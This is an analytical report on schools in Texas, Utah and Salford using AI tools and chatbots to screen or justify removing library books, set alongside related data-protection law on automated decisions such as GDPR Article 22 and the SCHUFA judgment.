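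The law is less clear about books that districts already own. In *Senate Bill 13 Requirements Related to School Library Materials* (2025), a letter to administrators, the Texas Education Agency told districts to adopt a purchasing policy, give parents access to the catalogue and post a challenge form. It did not tell them to review their collections. But the Texas Legislature also required the state's library standards to prohibit the "possession" of indecent or profane material as well as its purchase, and a cautious school board could reasonably think that this covered old books too. The state library commission had until April 2026 to write those standards, so a district that started reviewing in autumn 2025 had little guidance beyond the bare definitions. A year later, a state senator complained that the law "really doesn't address the books that are on the shelves", and Shannon Trejo,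 the deputy education commissioner, agreed, Zeeble reported.

Senate Bill 13 sets no penalty for a district that keeps a book it should have removed. The risk to staff is mostly political. Trustees must vote on book lists in public, and administrators and librarians fear for their jobs. Frank Strong, an Austin teacher and co-director of the Texas Freedom to Read Project, told The Texas Tribune that he asks himself about each book in his classroom, "Am I willing to lose my job over this particular book?"

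The pressure increased in August 2026, when Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick said that even one book could be enough to lower a district's rating, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Patrick to Texas school districts*. That would require a new law, but the threat is serious because the state can take over a district that fails for several years. Patrick made the threat almost a year after the three districts began screening, so it can't be why they started.

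Removing too many books carries less risk. Families can complain, but they have little chance of winning a free speech case because a federal appeals court ruled against library patrons in Llano County, Texas.

### Leander's 40 paused books

Leander's administrators wrote a rubric based on Senate Bill 12 and used it to score more than 300 titles for their risk of breaking the law. They used AI for the first part of the work, then made the final decisions themselves after what the district called a manual review. In September 2025 they told teachers to stop using about 40 of the books, including *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *Les Misérables*, *The House on Mango Street* and Frederick Douglass's account of his life in slavery.

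The rubric covered much more than the law's rules on staff duties. According to The Forward, it rated a book high risk if the book "suggests policy change or advocacy", treats representation as an inequity in need of a remedy, or has frequent "sensitive themes". It also ruled out books in which a change of pronoun or name is central to the story. Douglass wrote to persuade people to abolish slavery, so it is hard to teach his work without advocacy coming up. A person or a chatbot could apply this rubric correctly and still pause a book that the law allows.

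*The Devil's Arithmetic* by Jane Yolen was the only book on the eighth-grade list that the district paused. Its heroine, a Jewish American girl, travels back in time to Poland during the Second World War and ends up in a death camp. Strong suspected that the book was flagged because identity is central to the story. The girl also goes by another name after she travels back, so a careless reading of the rule on name changes might have led to the flag, though this is a guess. Anyone who had read the book would know that the new name has nothing to do with gender.

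In October the district reinstated all but four of the books, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Leander ISD reinstates dozens of books after being removed from classrooms*. Administrators had approved all 40 pauses, so they reversed about 90% of their own decisions in around a month. The AI's error rate can't be calculated from this, because the published figures do not show how many titles the AI flagged or how many of those flags the administrators rejected. The reversals do cast doubt on the "manual" review, which could mean that someone read each book against the rubric or only that someone read the AI's answers.

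The four books that stayed on hold were *Stamped*, *Melissa*, *Gracefully Grayson* and *The 57 Bus*. The first is a history of racist ideas, and the other three are about transgender or nonbinary young people. They fit the subjects of Senate Bill 12 much more closely than *Les Misérables* does, which suggests that the administrators read the law more narrowly the second time. The district had said it was waiting for guidance from the state education agency and the Texas Association of School Boards, but it did not mention any in its statement on the reinstatement. The administrators may have changed their minds because of such guidance or because of the heavy criticism the district had received.

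The district already had a better way to review disputed books. The National Coalition Against Censorship (2025) told the trustees in a letter that district policy called for a committee to review challenged teaching material, including at least one teacher who had used the book or knew its contents. No parent had formally challenged *The Devil's Arithmetic*, according to Strong, so the district did not have to convene a committee. The coalition also relayed a report that some teachers were removing similar books on their principals' instructions, so reinstating the 40 titles would not necessarily have brought those books back.

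Some features of Leander's process made mistakes easy to undo. The district wrote "paused for review SB 12" next to each paused title on its list of approved books, so teachers and parents could see exactly which books were affected. Many of these books stayed in the libraries. Teachers had also taught many of them and could immediately say what they contained.

### Pearland's purchase list

At a meeting in September 2025, Pearland's trustees had to consider a purchase list of 1,400 titles. The board's vice president, Kris Schoeffler, said he had "some trepidation about voting for something I didn't review" but did not want to slow the librarians down or second-guess them, according to the Hearst report quoted by Off the Kuff. The trustees themselves consulted ChatGPT, which flagged 57 books, including a graphic adaptation of *Lord of the Flies*, several books about serial killers and a handful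 with "queer" in the title.

Lack of time is a convincing reason for using ChatGPT on the whole list, since reading 1,400 books in the 30 days of public notice would mean reading about 47 a day. It is a much weaker reason for not checking the 57 flagged titles. Texas requires at least two reviews from professional journals for each library book, so a trustee could have learned a good deal about the flagged titles from 114 short reviews. The trustee could also have asked the librarians who chose the books.

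The trustees considered blocking some of the 57 books but approved certain titles because the district's libraries already had copies, according to a Hearst report caption reproduced in beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*. Existing copies probably mattered because Senate Bill 13 exempts extra copies from board approval. But whether a library already owns a book has no bearing on whether ChatGPT was right to flag it. If a book is indecent, the existing copy is as much of a problem as a new one, so a trustee who believed the flag should have wanted to review that copy instead of buying another.

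Books on a purchase list have less protection than books in a library. The rule against targeting a book solely for its ideas or its characters' backgrounds covers only removal, so it does not apply when a trustee rejects a proposed purchase because the title contains "queer."

In March 2026 the board was still arguing about individual titles. Foreman reports in *PISD board* that Schoeffler pulled six books from that month's list because he was concerned about sexually explicit content. Another trustee, Toni Carter, complained that one member wanted to pull half a dozen every month. "We have not decided as a board that these books are unacceptable," she said. Schoeffler replied that the books were not being pulled and would be the first to be reviewed once the board had a review process. The trustees agreed that they needed a workshop or a committee.

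Foreman does not mention ChatGPT, and Schoeffler may have found the six titles without it. Either way, the delay kept students from borrowing the books. In a formal challenge, the board has to vote and consider any reviews by academic experts, but a title that one trustee takes off a purchase list can wait for months without a vote on its contents.

### New Braunfels closes its libraries

On October 13, 2025, the New Braunfels school board closed all its middle and high school libraries while the district checked their books. The libraries held more than 50,000 titles, according to Texas Public Radio's *New Braunfels ISD closes middle school, high school libraries to review collection* (2025). The board called the closure "a precautionary and responsible step". Speaking about such cases in general, Foote thought organised political pressure was the more likely reason.

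The board voted to reopen the libraries after a public outcry, according to an October 28 update from PEN America. To finish the review in those 15 days, staff would have had to clear more than 3,300 titles a day. They continued the review after the libraries reopened. District records show that staff had reviewed or would review more than 3,000 books using AI, according to K-12 Dive. At six hours per book, reading them all would take nine people a year of full-time work.

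By early 2026 the district had removed or restricted about 1,500 books or moved them to older readers. PEN America counted more than 600 in high schools, more than 800 in middle schools and about 60 in elementary schools. Some decisions were much milder than others. Moving *Romeo and Juliet* from a middle school to a high school leaves it available to teenagers. But the district also marked the picture books *In the Night Kitchen*, which shows a naked child, and *When Aidan Became a Brother*, which has a transgender character, as "Weeded: SB 13".

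The records don't show that staff accepted half of the AI's 3,000 flags, because some of the 1,500 books could have been removed for reasons unrelated to a flag. The Texas Freedom to Read Project thinks the district was targeting any book originally written for adults. The labels in the records include "Adult Tag" and "adult classics move up", and the affected books include *Guinness World Records 2019* and a memoir by the swimmer Katie Ledecky. An AI searching for indecent content would have little reason to flag either book, but a rule against books catalogued as adult would cover both. The mistake with those titles may have come from a rule that people chose, with AI playing little or no part.

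The district also made some exceptions by hand. It put *The Great Gatsby*, *Crime and Punishment* and two Jane Austen novels in a restricted section under the label "AP Lit", apparently because students read them for Advanced Placement literature, a college-level course. So someone had considered how the school used these books. Books that no course required did not get this protection, although a library exists partly to provide such books.

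Amanda Hunt, the former lead librarian, said the district kept using AI after librarians had reported its errors. According to OutSmart, the district also used the flags to decide which titles to remove from order lists. The administrators who kept the software may have trusted it more than they trusted the librarians, and they may also have wanted proof that they had done something. Hunt's account is consistent with both explanations.

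### How Bookmarked produces a flag

New Braunfels bought software from Bookmarked, a Dallas company. Its chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that the company did not search the contents of books. But 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* reports that in emails to the district, Bookmarked promised AI content analysis, monitoring of what the public and activists wrote about a book, and records of whether other districts had kept or removed it. The company also offered a "truly defensible process", which is almost exactly what Bridgette Exman had wanted from ChatGPT in Mason City.

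District staff seem to have thought that the software judged content. In November 2025 an elementary school librarian wrote to colleagues that they had agreed to act only on material found "pervasively" in a book taken as a whole. Based on the AI's comments, the librarian thought that "if it has any content at all, it flags", and also suspected that Bookmarked flagged more books each time someone ran it, but was not certain about either point.

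Both accounts would fit if the AI summarises what other people have written about a book, because it could then comment on the book's sex scenes without processing any of the text. It would also flag books for "any content at all", because activists' reviews list only the offending passages. Wandler's description would then be accurate, and "content analysis" would be a misleading name for what the company sold. Alternatively, Bookmarked may have been offering a feature that Wandler did not count as part of the current version, or the emails may have overstated what the software could do.

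A district could easily test whether the software processes a book's text or only matches its title by running it on a new or obscure book that contains an explicit scene but has attracted no reviews or complaints. Software that processes the text should flag the book, while software that only matches titles would have no reviews or complaints to draw on.

The growing number of flags is easier to explain if the software matches titles against lists kept by districts and activists. As those lists grow, the same library would get more flags on each run, even though its books haven't changed. If a chatbot produces some of the comments, random variation could also add a few flags.

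The librarian's complaint also exposes a problem with the law. Senate Bill 13 bans "pervasively vulgar" material, which requires judging the whole book, but it separately bans material "containing indecent content", which might be a single scene. The district had told its librarians to apply the first test, while the software appeared to apply something like the second. A flag could be correct under one clause and wrong under the other. Even under the second clause, the presence of sex is not enough, because the scene must be "patently offensive".

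Bookmarked aimed to release its planned content-based version in August 2026. That version would need the right to use copyrighted text, which suggests that the earlier version did not have the text of the books. It is unclear whether Bookmarked released it on time. The Texas Freedom to Read Project published a report in October 2026 on how districts had carried out the two laws, but its volunteers had requested the records in the first half of the year, before the planned release.

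A flag based on a book's content could include the passage that triggered it. A bill to require AI review (Texas Legislature, 2025) would have made the reviewing company provide the flagged content, its context and the reason for the rating.

### How one removal can become twelve

The planned version of Bookmarked would also include a database of books that other districts had banned, so its users could still see flags based on those districts' decisions. PEN America has warned that AI could spread bans faster if it recommends removing books because other districts banned them, Texas Public Radio reported.

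Suppose, with invented numbers, that one district reads a novel and removes it. A hundred other districts own the novel, and their software now flags it. If 3% of them remove it because of the flag, that adds three removals. The next time the software runs, the flag lists four districts, which looks more serious. If 8% of the remaining 97 now remove the book, that adds about eight more. Twelve districts have then removed the novel, and only one of them has read it.

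Real ban totals have the same weakness. Patricia McCormick's *Sold* was the most widely banned book in the country in 2025-26, with bans in 25 districts, according to FOX 7 Austin. Those bans could reflect 25 careful reviews, or a few reviews that many other districts copied. Districts may also have banned the book independently because it is popular and contains disturbing scenes. Distinguishing these explanations would require the date of each decision and the reason for it.

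The lists can also make a mild decision look severe. PEN America counts a book as banned if a school restricts it to older students, or removes it for review and does not return it for weeks. That definition is sensible for measuring students' access, but Bookmarked compares titles with PEN America's list, among others. Leander's pause of *To Kill a Mockingbird* probably met the definition, as did New Braunfels' decision to move it from middle schools to high schools. Bookmarked could then flag the novel for a third district, even though Leander has put it back in class and New Braunfels' high schools can still lend it.

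Wandler told K-12 Dive that he shared the concern about districts repeatedly removing the same books. His company promised to show which districts had kept a book, which could help reviewers question the AI's flags. For example, a reviewer would have reason to doubt a flag on a novel if two districts had removed it but 40 had examined and kept it. This would help only if districts recorded their decisions to keep books, and they have little reason to do so when nobody has filed a challenge.

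### The case for screening with software

Administrators who use these tools say librarians and teachers have more important work than investigating thousands of titles. Sean Maika, superintendent of North East ISD in San Antonio, planned to use Bookmarked to find books that people had challenged elsewhere. He compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack and said staff needed their time for students. Bookmarked charges $2 to $3 per student a year, which is probably cheap compared with paying people to read the books.

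Wandler says the software automates only the research, and educators decide which books stay. "We're just showing them the data," he said. A list of controversial titles is useful to a district that wants advance warning of a dispute, even if every complaint is unfounded. A superintendent could use it to prepare a defence of *Beloved* before anyone objects. The list is much less useful for deciding whether a book breaks the law.

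Kevin Brown, who heads the Texas Association of School Administrators, told K-12 Dive that school leaders are in a "no-win situation" because people criticise them whether they remove a book or keep it. Instead of screening books, a district might stop buying them. Lubbock ordered no library books from August 2025 to February 2026 "because of the implementation of SB 13", The Texas Tribune reported. Students may be better off if software gives nervous trustees enough confidence to keep buying books, though New Braunfels had the software and still suspended new purchases indefinitely.

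Librarians say districts already had people who could do this work. In the Hearst report, Kalyn Gensic, a librarian in Abilene, called it "pretty disturbing" to use AI to second-guess lists that trained librarians had compiled. Rachael Welsh, a high school librarian, accepted that librarians can't read every title but said she knew which student she was buying each book for, information that a chatbot given a purchase list does not have.

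Bookmarked also has a commercial interest in the law, since it benefits when districts believe they must do a large review. Wandler testified in favour of an earlier version of Senate Bill 13 in 2023, saying it would "empower parental access". He says the lobbying and consulting firm Moak Casey owns a share of Bookmarked. Moak Casey has given money to Angela Paxton, who wrote the law, and to Governor Greg Abbott, who signed it. These ties don't show that Bookmarked's flags are wrong, and Wandler says the company wants to be neutral and to protect books.

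### Activists' AI reviews in Utah

Activists outside the schools also use AI, and school committees receive their reviews as evidence. BLOCKADE, the program that scores books with a word list and a chatbot, exports its results as a PDF that resembles the book reports Moms for Liberty made popular. People can attach such reports to a formal challenge, which in Texas takes the book off the shelves until the district acts on the challenge.

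404 Media describes a more careful operation in Utah, where Brooke Stephens runs a review site called Rated Books. Utah's "bright-line" rule treats a book with certain depictions of sexual conduct as harmful to minors, regardless of its literary merit. Reviewers for the site ask several AI models whether a passage breaks the rule, and Stephens told 404 Media that three people also take part. Stephens, who campaigns to remove books, wrote to fellow activists that AI "generally errs on the side of over-application", and by her own account she overrode flags that she thought went too far.

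In Utah, a mistake can affect the whole state, because every public school must remove a title once three districts, or two districts and five charter schools, have removed it. By spring 2026 the state had banned more than two dozen books this way. If the same review persuades committees in three districts, the law counts their decisions as three separate judgements, much as a title matcher does.

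Jessica Horton, who monitors book challenges in her children's district, has won some appeals against review committees. She says she succeeded where committees had relied on Rated Books reviews that took passages out of context. Her appeals are useful evidence that a second review can correct the first. They are weaker evidence about AI, because 404 Media does not report whether AI helped write those reviews, and a person can take a passage out of context just as easily. Horton also thinks the reviews influence committees before they start, since the first thing members see is a warning that the book is "porn".

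An affiliate of Rated Books now sells AI scans for $5 that list page numbers and quote the passages. A committee can check such a scan in a few minutes, which is an advantage over a one-word answer or a title match. But the check would confirm only that the passages exist. To judge the whole book, members would still have to read the pages the scan leaves out.

### Who reviewed the flags, and what came back

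| | Leander | Pearland | New Braunfels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books screened | More than 300 titles for class use | 1,400 proposed purchases | More than 3,000 library titles, some still awaiting review |
| Source of the flags | AI and a rubric | ChatGPT | Bookmarked and the district's own tools |
| Who could reject a flag | Administrators | Trustees | Administrators; librarians could report errors |
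| What reviewers could consult | Books that teachers already used | Professional reviews, and copies of some titles | The books, but far too many to read |
| Result | About 40 paused, all but four reinstated | 57 flagged, some approved as extra copies | About 1,500 removed, restricted or moved up |

None of these districts published a count of false flags, so readers can't use the results to rank the tools. Leander's high rate of reversal partly reflects the district's willingness to correct itself, though it may make its screening look the worst. New Braunfels cleared some titles on its public list but has not returned books on Leander's scale. KSAT also found that the district's records didn't match its public list, which made it harder for parents to know which removals to question.

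Automation bias is hard to establish in any of the three districts. Pearland's trustees were short of time before they had any flags, and Schoeffler was still objecting to books months later. Leander's administrators used a rubric so broad that it could have produced most of the pauses without AI. The evidence is strongest in New Braunfels where, by Hunt's account, administrators followed the software even after people who had the books in hand reported mistakes. But the board there had closed the libraries before most of this screening began, so it was already inclined to restrict books.

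The law did not force these results. Kasey Meehan of PEN America told K-12 Dive that some Texas districts had reviewed almost no books while others had overhauled their libraries. Hunt now works at a nearby school where, she says, staff immediately reject any challenge based only on a book's LGBTQ characters.

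## The Lowry Academy in Salford, where AI wrote the reasons for removing books

New state laws pushed districts in Texas and Iowa to screen their books. The Lowry Academy, a state secondary school for 11- to 16-year-olds in Salford, Greater Manchester, had no such law to comply with. Its staff began removing library books in November 2025 anyway, and AI wrote the reasons. The librarian resigned, and Salford City Council upheld a safeguarding complaint against her. ("Safeguarding" is the British term for protecting children from harm.)

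Most of the evidence comes from the librarian and from school documents seen by Index on Censorship, a charity that campaigns for free expression. The charity's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) calls her Emily to protect her identity. The Mill, a Manchester newspaper, identified the school in *Revealed*, which reports that the school says it does not "recognise" her version of events. The Mill could not reach Emily, and the school has not published its own detailed account.

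### From one book to 193 entries

The dispute began with Laura Bates's *Men Who Hate Women*, a nonfiction book about misogynist networks. Emily had ordered it after safeguarding training on the same subject and shelved it in a section for the oldest students, where nobody had borrowed it. The headteacher saw it in a slideshow of recommended reading and told her to remove it from the library, saying it exposed students to misogynistic beliefs. Emily moved it to the staff library.

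The school then opened an investigation. Emily met with the head of human resources and the designated safeguarding lead, who is in charge of child protection. The next morning she found gaps where comics and graphic novels had been, and the school soon closed the library.

Emily says managers then asked her to audit the remaining books. She had to remove any that were not written for children, had themes that might upset them, or could be inappropriate or a safeguarding risk. Nobody defined "inappropriate". She spent a day taking 15 to 20 books off the shelves, including biographies of Second World War airmen, because they were not written for children.

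The school later sent her a spreadsheet called the "final List of alleged books with inappropriate content". It has 193 entries but far fewer separate works. About a third are manga, mostly individual volumes of long series, and one volume of *Tokyo Ghoul* appears twice. News reports therefore give the total as "more than 130" or "nearly 200".

On December 9, 2025, the school reported Emily to the council, according to Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026). She already faced a possible charge of gross misconduct. She went on sick leave and then resigned, which stopped the school's disciplinary case but not the council's. The council met on January 5, 2026, and decided that month that she had caused no direct harm but had failed to follow safeguarding procedures. Emily had to formally request her own data to find out why.

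The school denies that it "banned" any books. In a statement quoted by Salford Now (2026), it said it had audited the library because some books were "neither age-appropriate nor content-appropriate", then returned them to the shelves in age categories. It removed only "a very small number" that it considered unsuitable even for older children.

This may well describe how things ended. It doesn't contradict the documents, which show that the books were initially removed, and Index on Censorship confirms that at least one, Dean Atta's *The Black Flamingo*, came back. But the school has not said which books it kept out or how long the others were missing, and its statement doesn't mention AI or the librarian.

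Age categories are reasonable for a school that takes 11-year-olds. The list includes several of George R.R. Martin's *Game of Thrones* novels, which many librarians would hesitate to lend to the youngest students. But Emily was already separating some books by age, so the school could have discussed extending her system without an investigation.

### "Broadly accurate"

The spreadsheet gives reasons for removal beside the titles. In another document, someone at the school acknowledged that AI had generated the "categorisation", then wrote, "I consider this classification to be broadly accurate."

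The AI's reasons for removal often described the books accurately. For Nicholas Sparks's *The Notebook*, it wrote "romantic drama about enduring love and memory loss", which is a fair summary of the novel but not a reason to remove it. Someone could have argued that Sparks wrote it for adults or that the memory loss might upset a child, but the AI's text gave neither reason. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with the project on the American history of plastics, which it summarised correctly and then labelled DEI.

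The reasons given for removing Michelle Obama's memoir, *Becoming*, were racism and political themes. Her book covers both, but listing a book's subjects doesn't show whether its author is promoting racism or describing life with it. Carol Webb, who chairs the School Libraries Group of CILIP, the professional body for UK librarians, said that nonfiction written to reduce racial injustice had been labelled "racist" as the reason for removal. Melrose (2026) also spoke to Nova Reid for *Erasing histories and voices*. Reid said the school had judged her book on anti-racism, *The Good Ally*, "inappropriate and discriminatory".

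The entry for Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Soul Music* was worse. The AI classified it as "adult audience content" that "may include sexual material, violence, abuse, substance misuse, or psychologically distressing themes". The School Libraries Group, which added comments to the list for Emily's defence, said none of this was true. That goes slightly too far, since the heroine has lost both her parents, which some children might find distressing. But a list of five things a book "may include" would fit almost any adult novel, which suggests that the AI's description was a guess based on the author or the title.

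Some of the reasons did raise a real question about age. Elliott reports in *Librarian 'gobsmacked' after school uses AI to remove 200 books from shelves* that the AI listed the graphic novel of *1984* for "themes of torture, violence, sexual coercion". James O'Barr's *The Crow* is about a woman's rape and murder. The School Libraries Group said it was one of the best-selling independent graphic novels of all time, but its sales don't settle whether a 12-year-old should borrow it. Emily had a better answer, which was to keep the book near her desk, away from younger students, and warn anyone who borrowed it about the contents. She also pointed out that other books in the library dealt with rape, including *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*.

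So most of the descriptions could be "broadly accurate" without justifying most of the removals. The school had to decide whether each book suited its students, and at what age, and it couldn't do that from a list of themes.

It also matters what staff asked the AI to do. A reason is evidence against a book only if the AI is more likely to produce one for an unsuitable book than for a suitable one:

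likelihood ratio = chance of getting a reason if the book is unsuitable ÷ chance of getting a reason if the book is suitable

If staff gave the AI a list of titles and asked for a reason to remove each one, it would probably supply one almost every time. The chance of getting a reason would then be close to 1 for both suitable and unsuitable books, and the ratio of the two chances would also be close to 1. The presence of a reason should therefore not change anyone's opinion of a book. Stroshane's request for educational merits had the same weakness, because an AI would probably supply merits for almost any book too.

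### Did AI choose the books?

Many news reports said or implied that AI helped to select the books. Elliott's article for the radio station LBC says senior staff used AI to "earmark" books for removal, but later says nobody knows whether AI helped to select them. The Mill describes the three criteria for Emily's audit as AI-generated, a detail missing from Index on Censorship's account. Webb called the whole list AI-generated. The published extracts from the school's documents support only the narrower claim that AI wrote the categories.

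Better evidence suggests that people chose the books before using AI. The headteacher objected to *Men Who Hate Women* after seeing it on a slide, and the first gaps appeared on the shelves the morning after Emily's meeting. A school email then described the list as the books that the safeguarding lead "has removed from the library". According to one of the school's reports, several books had apparently been removed because of "assumptions about potential themes or their classification as adult texts". Staff can make such assumptions from a cover or a blurb, but the safeguarding lead could also have asked a chatbot before going to the shelves.

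Whoever made the list probably worked from the library's own stock, because it has gaps that a chatbot asked to name unsuitable comics would be unlikely to leave. It includes 11 volumes of the manga *Death Note* but not the second or sixth, and only the fourth and fifth volumes of *Heartstopper*, Alice Oseman's graphic novels about two boys who fall in love. Someone could have pulled the books off a shelf or pasted the catalogue into a chatbot. The list also has no obvious biography of a wartime airman, so it probably leaves out some of the books that Emily removed herself.

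If staff chose the books and then asked AI for reasons, automation bias can't explain the choice, because they had no automated recommendation to trust when they made it. The AI's text would then be a justification after the fact, much like the "DEI Rationale" column in the spreadsheet of humanities grants. Neither a more accurate chatbot nor training staff to distrust AI would have kept *Becoming* on the shelf. It might have helped to require anyone removing a book to give their own reason and hear from the librarian first. If AI picked the books, the school should instead check a sample of the AI's flags.

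Automation bias could still have occurred later. Whoever wrote "broadly accurate" was reviewing the AI's work and may have trusted it too much. Officials who saw the spreadsheet afterwards could have assumed its reasons came from someone who had read the books. The published accounts don't show whether the academy trust or the council saw those reasons.

No outside deadline forced the school to finish quickly, and it already employed someone who knew the collection, although by then she was the subject of the investigation. Lack of time might still explain why staff wanted AI to write the reasons. At six hours a book, one person would need about 22 working weeks to read 130 titles.

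A few ordinary records would settle most of this. The chatbot's history would show when staff asked about the books and whether they asked "which of these books are unsuitable?" or "why are these books unsuitable?" It might also show whether staff removed any book that the AI had cleared. The spreadsheet's version history would show whether the titles were there before the reasons, and the library's computer system may have logged when staff withdrew each book. Academies are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can ask for these records, though the school could refuse to release some.

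### Why the librarian answered for the list

Schools in England have no legal duty to run a library or employ a librarian, and no statutory guidance sets out what a library should stock. The Lowry Academy relied instead on general rules, chiefly government guidance for schools on safeguarding (*Keeping Children Safe in Education*, or KCSIE) and on relationships and sex education. The school's investigation report called the failure to keep students from inappropriate books "a serious safeguarding breach under KCSIE 2025". It also expressed concern that the school's reputation would have suffered if parents had found out.

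A school's duty to protect children extends to its library, but that general duty provides no test for deciding whether *The Da Vinci Code* is harmful. The people applying it had only their own impressions and the AI's descriptions to go on, and they don't seem to have known the books especially well. A senior member of staff objected to the name of Emily's "Life 101" section because it recalled the television programme *Room 101*, which took its name from *1984*. The same report discussed removing the graphic novel of *1984*.

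The headteacher started the process by objecting to a single book. The safeguarding lead then removed others, alleged that they were unsuitable, and reported Emily to the council. The investigation recommended continuing the audit until the safeguarding lead was "satisfied", so the person who made the allegation would decide when the library was safe.

Emily says her line manager signed off on every purchase and had checked the slideshow that included Bates's book. The school says the manager approved purchases only for budgetary reasons. If so, the school had no second check on the books' contents. If the manager did consider the contents, they share responsibility for the choices. Other staff had ordered some of the books on the list, and some, including *Heartstopper*, were in the library before Emily arrived in 2023. She says the school had defended *Heartstopper* and *The Black Flamingo*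 when a parent complained.

The school belongs to United Learning, the largest academy trust in the country, which runs state schools independently of local councils. The trust's safeguarding lead looked at examples the school had supplied and said some would be "indefensible to parents". The safeguarding lead also said library materials should reflect the school's "values and ethos". The school's website lists its values as aspiration, respect, confidence, creativity and resilience, and the cricketer Andrew Flintoff's autobiography does not obviously conflict with any of them.

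Four people attended the council's meeting: two from the school, a chair and an administrator. Nobody represented Emily or librarians. According to the minutes seen by Index on Censorship, the school's senior vice-principal said the books were inappropriate and did not fit the curriculum. Those present discussed only a few titles and did not mention how many the school had removed. The chair "confirmed" that several were adult literature "and therefore unsuitable for a school setting". By that reasoning, schools could not teach *Macbeth* or *Frankenstein*, which students read for their GCSE exams at 16.

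Emily suffered the consequences largely because the school treated a disagreement about books as an allegation about a person. A committee reviewing a challenged book decides only whether it belongs in the library, whereas a safeguarding inquiry examines whether an adult put children at risk, and its finding can affect that person's future employment. Caroline Roche, then chair of the School Libraries Group, predicted that Emily would never be able to work in a school again, and schools normally disclose substantiated allegations in references. UK data-protection law on automated decisions seems unlikely to help her, since people made the decision about her conduct.

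Emily's resignation also ended the disciplinary process in which she could have defended the books one by one. The School Libraries Group's comments had gone to the school as part of her defence. Nothing published shows that the comments reached the council, or that anyone there asked how the school had arrived at its reasons.

### Responses since the story broke

The trust told The Mill that the school did not accept the allegations. It acknowledged Index on Censorship's questions but did not answer them before publication, and the council did not reply.

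Yasmin Qureshi, a local Labour MP, wrote to the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson. She asked what powers the government had to investigate, what guidance it had given schools about library books, and whether the Department for Education or the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, would look into the case.

In June 2025, before the removals, education minister Jacqui Smith told the House of Lords that the government had banned no books and that schools make their own choices (Parallel Parliament, *School Libraries*, 2025). She added that successive governments had decided not to collect figures on removals, partly to spare schools the work and partly to respect their autonomy. Lord Storey, a Liberal Democrat, worried that intimidated schools might withdraw books in a "knee-jerk reaction" and was surprised that nobody planned to give them guidance. On November 21, during the Lowry Academy's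 library dispute, another minister answered a written question asking for guidance on removing books from reading lists. She began her reply with the National Curriculum's requirement that teachers encourage wide reading (Parallel Parliament, *Literature*, 2025).

There are no official figures, and the best-known number comes from a 2024 Index on Censorship poll, in which 53% of school librarians said someone had asked them to remove books. Melrose reports that 56% of those librarians complied, or about three in ten of everyone polled. The poll covered all kinds of requests, so it doesn't show how often schools use AI to justify a removal.

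The National Education Union voted at its April 2026 conference to oppose censorship in school libraries. In *Teachers demand end to school library ‘censorship’ after school removed 130 books*, Elliott linked the vote to fears about "AI moderation tools", but the delegates quoted described pressure from people. One delegate had heard from librarians who had to take art books off the shelves because they contained historic nudes.

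Library bodies have focused on who should decide. Louis Coiffait-Gunn, CILIP's chief executive, criticised school leaders for turning to AI instead of a trained professional. CILIP has since set up an Intellectual Freedom Committee and wants a central system for reporting challenges to books. Webb said her group knew of two cases of schools using safeguarding to punish or frighten a librarian. Victoria Dilly, who runs the School Library Association, argued in Schools Week's *Growing concerns over censorship show the need to support school libraries* that every school needs a written collection policy and a process for handling concerns. Her association is preparing joint advice with other organisations, according to its *Censorship in School Libraries*.

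A policy of this kind would have given the headteacher a way to object to *Men Who Hate Women* without a disciplinary investigation. It would help most if it also protected librarians who followed it, because a school can still call a book a safeguarding risk after its own committee has approved it.

In July 2026 the House of Commons Education Committee recommended making school libraries a legal requirement. Beyond The Vote's *Reading for Pleasure* (2026) quotes the MPs as saying that libraries are "statutory requirements in prisons, but not schools". The department said it would respond to the recommendations, according to Schools Week's *Little evidence of impact of the national year of reading, MPs say*. This requirement would not by itself determine who may remove books from a school library.

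Schools were still asking for that guidance in November 2026. Tes' *Schools seek guidance on what to do with books by David Walliams* (2026) reports that, after many academy trusts removed the children's author's books, the Association of School and College Leaders planned to ask the department what schools should do with them. Safeguarding Network's *Books, authors, celebrities and safeguarding* advised that there was "no single automatic response that every school must follow".

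## What the law asks of the human reviewer

The Lowry Academy's staff had no legal test for deciding whether a book was unsuitable, and no rule on how carefully to check the AI's reasons. Other laws do regulate people who approve automated recommendations, but legislators wrote most of them to protect people from decisions about themselves, such as a refused loan or a failed exam. A student whose essay is flagged by a scanner therefore has a better claim under these laws than the readers of a removed novel.

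### Data protection and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. According to the regulation's preamble, such measures "should not concern a child".

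An organisation might try to get around Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" after each recommendation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

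The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had already found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how the score was calculated.

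Bookmarked's chief executive defended its book flags similarly, saying the company was "just showing them the data". If the court's reasoning applied to books, that defence would fail wherever staff removed nearly everything the software flagged.

The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". A percentage alone wouldn't settle that, just as a low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers approve decisions without checking them. It would help more to know whether the lender's staff looked at anything besides the score.

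### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its version still has the title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Parliament replaced its Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on February 5, 2026, and describes it as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system of safeguards.

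An English school may let software make many significant decisions alone, as long as the school informs the people affected and lets them respond, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as a student's health, religion or sexual orientation.

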